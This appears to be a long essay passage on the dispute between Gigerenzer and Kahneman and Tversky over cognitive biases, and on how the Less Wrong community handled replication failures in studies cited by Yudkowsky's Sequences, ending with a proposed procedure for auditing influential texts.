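A related defence is less successful. People tend to think that heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely than heads-heads-heads (HHH). Gigerenzer points out that in four flips, HHT appears in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and HHH in only 3, so the intuition is correct. But he also says it is wrong when the pattern is as long as the whole series, and Kahneman and Tversky had asked that kind of question in 1972. Of 92 people asked about families with six children, 75 thought the birth order girl-boy-girl-boy-boy-girl was more common than boy-girl-boy-boy-boy-boy, though the two are about equally common. The intuition may come from situations where it works, but these subjects still got the answer wrong.

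Gigerenzer also argues that biases do little harm. With Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, he reviewed more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could charge such a person for each swap indefinitely. They found no study in which this had happened. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none, and other work suggests there may be some. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff reported that adults who did better on a set of tests, including resistance to framing and sunk costs, had fewer bad outcomes in life. This is only a correlation, but it is the kind of evidence Gigerenzer asked for.

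### What the other side answered

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky said that Gigerenzer had attacked a caricature of their work. One of his objections was that probability theory sets no standard for judgments about single events, because many statisticians apply probability only to long-run frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved the probability of a single event. Most of the others, including anchoring, concerned quantities that anyone could check.

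They also denied that people judge well whenever they learn frequencies from experience. In a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, subjects diagnosed 250 imaginary patients with one of two diseases and found out after each diagnosis whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When the subjects later estimated how often a patient with a given symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if both diseases were equally common.

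Gigerenzer's rejoinder, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), argued that terms like "representativeness" were too vague to be tested. Kahneman and Tversky thought it was enough that representativeness could be measured, since subjects can rank how well a person fits a stereotype. Gigerenzer's argument is stronger here, because take-the-best makes a definite prediction for every pair of cities, whereas a measure of resemblance doesn't specify when people will rely on it.

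The psychologist Keith Stanovich defended the traditional standards differently, arguing that if the answer most people give to a problem were the sensible one, the most able people should not be the ones who reject it. In a 1998 study with Richard West, 29 of 150 students avoided the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, and they averaged 82 points more on the SAT, the US college admissions test, than the other 121. This is suggestive, but able students may be better at guessing what a test-setter wants. Stanovich and West also reported in 2008 that many biases, including anchoring, were nearly unrelated to ability when each person saw only one version of a problem.

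Shortcuts can also fail by Gigerenzer's own standard, accuracy. Collins, reviewing the 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, describes an experiment in which most portfolios of widely recognised companies beat the stock market. Prices were rising at the time, and in 2001 Michael Boyd found that picking recognised companies could do badly when prices fell. Recognition is also a poor guide to some dangers. Thorsten Pachur and Hertwig reported in 2006 that recognition identified the more common of two infectious diseases only about 60% of the time in Germany, partly because people have heard of diseases like cholera that hardly anyone there catches.

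### Attempts to settle the dispute

Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, argued that the two sides agreed on their main claims and differed mostly in rhetoric. Both accept that shortcuts often work and sometimes fail. Gigerenzer rejected this reconciliation because he thinks the dispute is about what good reasoning is, not how much of it people do. He is right that this disagreement remains, but it matters more for some findings than for others. It matters little when a student finishes a thesis weeks later than predicted, because that is a bad forecast by either side's standard.

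Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a compromise in 2020 called resource-rational analysis, an account of how someone should think when thinking takes time and effort. Suppose a first guess is 40 too high, each further moment of thought halves the remaining error, and a moment is worth 4 units of accuracy. The first three moments remove 20, 10 and 5 units of error, so they are worthwhile. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so a sensible person stops with an answer that is still 5 too high. This would make anchoring a reasonable result of limited time, although the evidence that people adjust steadily away from an anchor is weak. The approach also risks circularity, because a researcher who can freely choose how much a moment is worth can make almost any mistake look reasonable.

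In "The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition", Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that limited minds often have to choose between consistent beliefs and accurate ones. Using a different shortcut for each kind of question may give better answers overall, even if some of them contradict each other. On this view, someone who breaks the conjunction rule has inconsistent beliefs but may still have a good way of thinking. This is a reasonable defence of the person, but it doesn't justify the forecast, because two inconsistent probabilities can't both be right.

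### Whether the essays ignored this school

Gigerenzer says that supporters of the bias programme rarely cite research that contradicts it. By 2020, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article had more than 15,000 citations, while a 1967 review that found people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians had 479. Gigerenzer has also overlooked contrary work. In 2024 he called his group's repeat of the letter study the only one to date, but *Many Labs 3* had repeated the study eight years earlier.

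The charge is partly fair to Yudkowsky. None of the main studies in his biases chapter comes from Gigerenzer's group, and the chapter does not discuss whether probability theory is the right standard. His exchange with Loosemore shows that he knew of the objection to the Linda problem's wording and considered it refuted. But his earlier tutorial, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem" (2003), cites a 1995 paper by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage and explains a medical test by counting women instead of giving only percentages. Gigerenzer recommends this method, and reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from percentages, compared with 87% after they had learned to turn the percentages into counts.

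He was not unusual in this. In *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, Collins reports that Gigerenzer's name appears five times in the notes of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, once in the index and never in the main text.

In the Less Wrong post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* (late 2009), Kaj Sotala summarised the contest on German cities. He doubted that human shortcuts were close to optimal, but thought the opposing view "merits a bit more attention than it has had here so far". One reader suspected that the contest favoured the simple rule. Another suggested that if human shortcuts make good use of limited computing power, an AI without them might need far more of it to match a person.

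Stefan Schubert, who later led the experiments on whether people find extinction uniquely bad, sided with Kahneman and Tversky in *The Rationality Wars* (2014). He found Gigerenzer's claims "wildly overblown" and thought Stanovich's argument was strong. He also noted that the pessimists about human reasoning were more hopeful about self-improvement, because if people already reason well, they have little left to gain. A later Less Wrong post, *What is a cognitive bias*, assumes regular readers already know the idea that biases come from efficient ways of thinking.

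### Dangers that give no feedback

Under Gigerenzer's distinction between risk and uncertainty, extinction from AI is clearly a case of uncertainty, because nobody can list all the ways it might happen and there are no past cases. This is a serious problem for his own methods. Take-the-best needs past cases to show which clues are reliable. The recognition heuristic works only if people hear more about larger dangers than smaller ones, and no record shows whether they do. The low variance of simple heuristics doesn't help either when nobody can tell how large their bias is.

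Probability estimates have no track record here either. Gigerenzer warns of the "turkey illusion", a term he takes from Nassim Taleb. A turkey that a farmer has fed for 100 days might use a standard formula for repeated events, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and conclude that the chance of being fed tomorrow is 101/102, or 99%. The formula is reliable only if tomorrow resembles the past, but the farmer will kill the turkey tomorrow. Humanity's long survival is similarly weak evidence about the risk from a technology that has never existed before.

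A defender of probabilities can reply that a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and that any decision treats the danger as more or less likely. This is a good reason to use rough probabilities, but not to trust precise ones. The worried and sceptical forecasters brought together by the Forecasting Research Institute still gave very different estimates at the end. In 2022, Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen examined an alternative called robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that does well enough in many different scenarios. They asked whether this method relies on hidden probabilities, since someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

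Drawing on Gigerenzer would have changed the biases chapter's account of the public more than its advice to experts. Yudkowsky already distrusted experts who gave disasters tiny probabilities. But he attributed public neglect of extinction mainly to biases, while an ecological account suggests a simpler possibility. Someone who can do almost nothing about a danger, and will never find out whether their estimate was right, has little reason to spend time on it. Ignoring the danger may be sensible for that person even if the danger is large. This doesn't excuse a government or an AI company, whose decisions can affect the outcome and which can easily spend a few more weeks thinking about it.

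Forecasters do get feedback on some smaller questions about AI. A forecast of when a system will pass a particular test can sometimes be checked within months, so researchers can compare a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend, with a more elaborate model. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust a forecaster on the next test, but a much weaker reason to trust the same person's estimate of the risk of extinction.

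## How the rationalist community checked its own texts

Yudkowsky told his readers to give up a belief when the evidence for it fails. The rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better and who met largely through the Sequences and Less Wrong, had a chance to follow this advice during the replication crisis. Its members noticed the crisis early and criticized several well-known studies in detail. But nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the experiments Yudkowsky cited, and his texts received few corrections.

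### Early warnings

Less Wrong's wiki page *Replication Crisis* lists posts going back to the site's first year. In September 2009 Paul Crowley posted "Beware of WEIRD psychological samples" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). In July 2011 Carl Shulman wrote about a journal that had published evidence of people sensing the future, then rejected a failed replication because it did not publish replications.

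In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted "How to Fix Science". Six days later a reader called Morendil linked to failed replications of the study in which words about old age slowed students' walking. Kahneman did not send his open letter on priming until that September. Another reader shared "Power of Suggestion", a long article about the dispute. It described experiments in which people seemed to act on cues they hadn't noticed, and the reader warned that "our little community probably loves any results confirming such a picture".

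These warnings concerned psychology in general or a single line of research. To find out how the crisis affected the Sequences, someone would have had to check the citations one by one.

### The audit nobody did

In 2018 a Less Wrong reader asked how many "confirmed kills" there were among the ideas in the Sequences. Someone replied that looking up every study Yudkowsky mentioned would be possible but slow, and that they knew of no existing list. Another reader guessed that most of his references used older meanings of terms like "priming" and were more likely to survive. The guess was right about priming, because Yudkowsky relied on semantic priming.

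The question came up again a few years later. One commenter had proposed a full audit and built some tools for it, but nobody had offered to help. Others thought an audit would achieve little. They argued that the Center for Applied Rationality had developed its workshop exercises by trying them on participants, and that a way of thinking can be useful without being literally true. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky had presented the findings as facts that should change people's minds, and that it was too convenient to stop caring whether they were true once some had failed to replicate.

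The case against an audit is reasonable for practical advice. Someone who adds three weeks to every deadline can see whether it helps, even if the study of student theses fails to replicate. But nobody can use a workshop to test an explanation of why the public neglects extinction risk, so the evidence for it has to come from research.

AI could make an audit take less work. The Less Wrong post *LLM-based Fact Checking for Popular Posts?* tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on three texts with known errors. Gemini found a wrong formula in an article on probability, but missed it with web search turned on. It also found that a rule in Yudkowsky's introduction to quantum physics would double the total probability of detecting a photon. In one of Scott Alexander's book reviews, it missed a legal error that a government employee had already corrected. None of the texts was about a psychology experiment,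 and three texts are too few to estimate how often such a check would work. As of December 2026, the best models are much stronger, but there seems to be no published audit of the Sequences by people or by AI.

### The Good Samaritan study

Members of the community did check some famous experiments closely. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent theology students one at a time to another building to give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, or on careers. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the path. Students in a hurry helped less often, while the topic of the talk made no significant difference. Many people have retold the study as proof that thinking about kindness doesn't make anyone kinder.

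For *Good Samaritans in experiments* (2018), Less Wrong member Bucky looked up the figures from Darley and Batson's experiment. Of the students who had prepared a talk on the parable, 10 of 19 offered some help (53%), compared with 6 of 21 of the others (29%). Darley and Batson had too few subjects to detect even a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower in the parable group to 54 points higher, so the experiment can't show that the parable had no effect.

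Bucky also counted 18 p-values in the paper's main analyses, three of which seemed to reflect real effects. If the other 15 were independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Bucky suspected a false positive in a surprising result about religious attitudes and the kind of help students gave, which rested on only the 16 students who had helped.

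Bucky then made the opposite mistake and concluded that preparing the talk does increase helping. When a commenter called the figures merely suggestive, Bucky replied that the odds in favour were about 64 to 1 and that the data had raised them by a factor of 8 to 16. That factor is about right for comparing an increase in helping with a decrease. But even the best-fitting pair of helping rates makes the data only 3.4 times as likely as they would be if there were no effect.

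Less Wrong's moderators promoted the post as an example of the analysis they wanted to see. The post was useful, but a literature search would have turned up a similar criticism that the psychologist Anthony Greenwald published in 1975. The study it criticized is also not among the main ones in the biases chapter, so the post did not affect Yudkowsky's case.

### A list of failures

The researcher Gavin Leech checked many more findings in *Reversals in psychology* (2020), which summarised the evidence on dozens of famous claims, from power poses to the marshmallow test. Leech tried to report the best estimate of each effect instead of calling a replication a success or failure. The work later grew into the crowdsourced project that FORRT now runs.

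Leech's list overlaps little with the studies in the biases chapter. It has no entry for anchoring, the conjunction fallacy, scope neglect or the planning fallacy. Its entries on social priming affect Alexander's *Never Leave Your Room* more than anything by Yudkowsky. Its entry on Brian Wansink bears only indirectly on the supermarket sign in the biases chapter.

The clearest match is with "The Robbers Cave Experiment" (December 2007), an essay in the Sequences. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups, which soon became enemies. Yudkowsky wrote that the hostility began as soon as the groups learned of each other. Leech objected that the experimenters had orchestrated the conflict, had no control group, and had left out two other studies with negative results. These objections are good reasons not to treat the camp as evidence that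 hostility arises by itself, though people may still form hostile groups easily.

A finding's absence from a list of reversals is weak evidence that it replicates. Anchoring might be missing because it replicates well, or because nobody had suggested adding it. Leech wrote that cognitive psychology had a good replication rate apart from the listed failures. That is broadly true of the large anchoring effects, but a reader would not have learned from it that the letter study had problems.

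### The dispute over behavioural economics

In August 2021 Less Wrong readers had a much livelier argument about Kahneman and Tversky's work. Jason Hreha, a consultant on changing behaviour, had declared the field they inspired dead in *The Death Of Behavioral Economics*. He mainly attacked loss aversion, the idea that losing a sum of money matters more to people than gaining it. He cited a 2018 review by David Gal and Derek Rucker, which found no general tendency of this kind. Hreha concluded that if loss aversion can't be trusted, neither can anything else in the field.

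Alexander replied in *On Hreha On Behavioral Economics* that Gal and Rucker accept that most of the behaviour occurs but dispute its cause. Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $60 or lose them $40. They may fear the loss, or they may just prefer doing nothing. To separate these explanations, Gal removed the option of doing nothing. People had to divide $100 between a safe investment that returned 3% and an even bet with an average return of zero, and nearly 80% put some money on the bet. Alexander therefore called loss aversion "real, but not fundamental". He also cited newer work in which millionaires showed loss aversion over as little as $20, and a study of 4,098 people in 19 countries that replicated 94% of the items from Kahneman and Tversky's original research on risky choices.

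Alexander was more convincing on this point. A fair verdict on loss aversion is "holds but means something narrower", and one doubtful finding says little about others that rest on separate experiments. Hreha had a stronger case about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. In 126 trials by two American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic papers. Alexander replied that even 1.5% of 90 million unvaccinated Americans would be more than a million people. That is a good reason to run cheap nudges, but it doesn't justify the published figures.

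Alexander was least convincing on the identifiable victim effect. The killing of George Floyd had moved Americans more than statistics on police shootings, and he said that a hundred failed replications would not persuade him otherwise. He admitted that he sounded like someone defending homeopathy because it had cured his uncle. Floyd's death also differed from a statistic in many ways, including that millions of people watched it on video.

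The biases chapter has no section on loss aversion or nudging, but readers still connected these topics to the Sequences because Kahneman and Tversky are so prominent there. In the Less Wrong comments on *The Death of Behavioral Economics*, one reader offered to give $20 to charity for a clear explanation of the dispute, and another offered $10 for an explanation of how the replication crisis affects the Sequences. An academic answered the first request, saying that the dispute was a vigorous debate and not evidence of fraud. The second request seems to have gone unanswered.

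The Less Wrong user who had linked to Hreha's article added a note at the top of the post recommending Alexander's reply. This was better than what happened on Twitter, where, according to *Behavioral Economist at Work* (2021), people who had shared the article did not correct their posts.

### What changed in the books

The best opportunity to correct the Sequences came in December 2018, when MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, reissued the first two of the collection's six volumes. *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018) says that the editors had substantially rewritten "Predictably Wrong", the opening sequence on biases, to make it easier for new readers. It also says that they dropped most of another sequence, added glossaries and wrote out references that had been hidden in links, but it does not mention replication.

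The institute also kept a public list of errors in the 2015 edition. The *R:A-Z Errata* page lists a wrong formula for a conditional probability, and its edit history shows readers correcting "loathe" to "loath" and fixing a link that led to the wrong blog comment. In a separate thread, *Erratum for From AI to Zombies*, a reader wrote that so many psychological findings had failed that there "should be material for errata about that part by now".

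The editors were willing to annotate technical faults they knew about. The essay on quantum physics, for example, has a note warning students that Yudkowsky's rule for mirrors differs from the textbook rule. A similar note on the Robbers Cave or supermarket experiments would take two or three sentences.

The remaining four volumes have not appeared in revised form. In September 2026, the book's web page still listed them as due "over the coming months". The essays on evolutionary psychology, including the one on parental grief, are in the third volume, so the book still has their 2015 text.

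On Less Wrong, members have recorded the crisis mostly outside the essays themselves. The wiki says that some irreproducible results, "like Priming", appeared in early posts, but it doesn't explain that semantic priming is reliable. A moderator took *Never Leave Your Room* off the recommended list, and a member shared Kelly's critique of *When Prophecy Fails* within days of its publication in November 2025. None of this helps a reader who reaches an old essay through a search engine. Members also reassess older posts in a yearly review, but it began with posts from 2018 and so misses most of the Sequences, which were written a decade earlier.

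### Whether scientists do better

Academic psychologists are also slow to drop findings that fail. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

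Clark, Connor and Isch found a somewhat larger effect in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023). They estimated that 228 papers that had failed to replicate received an average of 14% fewer citations over 14 years than they otherwise would have. Some of the remaining citations may come from critics, but probably not many. Horizons, in *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, reports another study in which only 12% of publications that cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

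Scientists respond much faster to retractions than to failed replications. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* reviews evidence that they quickly stop citing retracted papers and become more wary of similar work. One likely reason is that journals put the retraction notice on the paper itself, and reference software such as Zotero can warn anyone who has saved a copy. A failed replication is a separate paper that readers have to find. Yudkowsky's readers have the same problem, but the people who run Less Wrong could solve it more easily than psychologists can, because they control the pages where the essays appear.

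### Keeping an influential text current

The gaps in these efforts suggest a procedure for any influential text that relies on experiments:

1. List each claim taken from a study, along with the argument that depends on it.
2. Compare the claim with the original paper. This step alone would have caught the biases chapter's mistake about bystanders.
3. Search for direct replications, retractions and rival explanations, including any published before the text.
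4. Put a dated note beside the claim, and leave the original wording visible.
5. Repeat the search every few years, starting with the claims that support the most.

Identifying which findings support a belief is a first step that is easy to skip, but later corrections depend on it. After reading Hreha's article, one commenter on Less Wrong wanted to trust the field less but could not tell which beliefs to revise, because they had long since merged the individual findings into a general impression.

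One person could check the sixty or so references in the biases chapter in about six weeks, at half a day each. The 333 essays in the Sequences would take much longer, so an editor might begin with a random sample, as some members already do in the "epistemic spot checks" listed under Less Wrong's *Epistemic Review*. If 20% of a book's claims are wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If 5% are wrong, the chance is 40%. A sample like this can show whether a book is generally careless, but it would miss most of the errors.

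AI could do much of the searching if a person checks its findings against the papers. The notes need dates because a careful check can go out of date quickly. Leech dated his figures March 2020, and within two years other researchers had published the large replications of the Linda problem and of psychophysical numbing.
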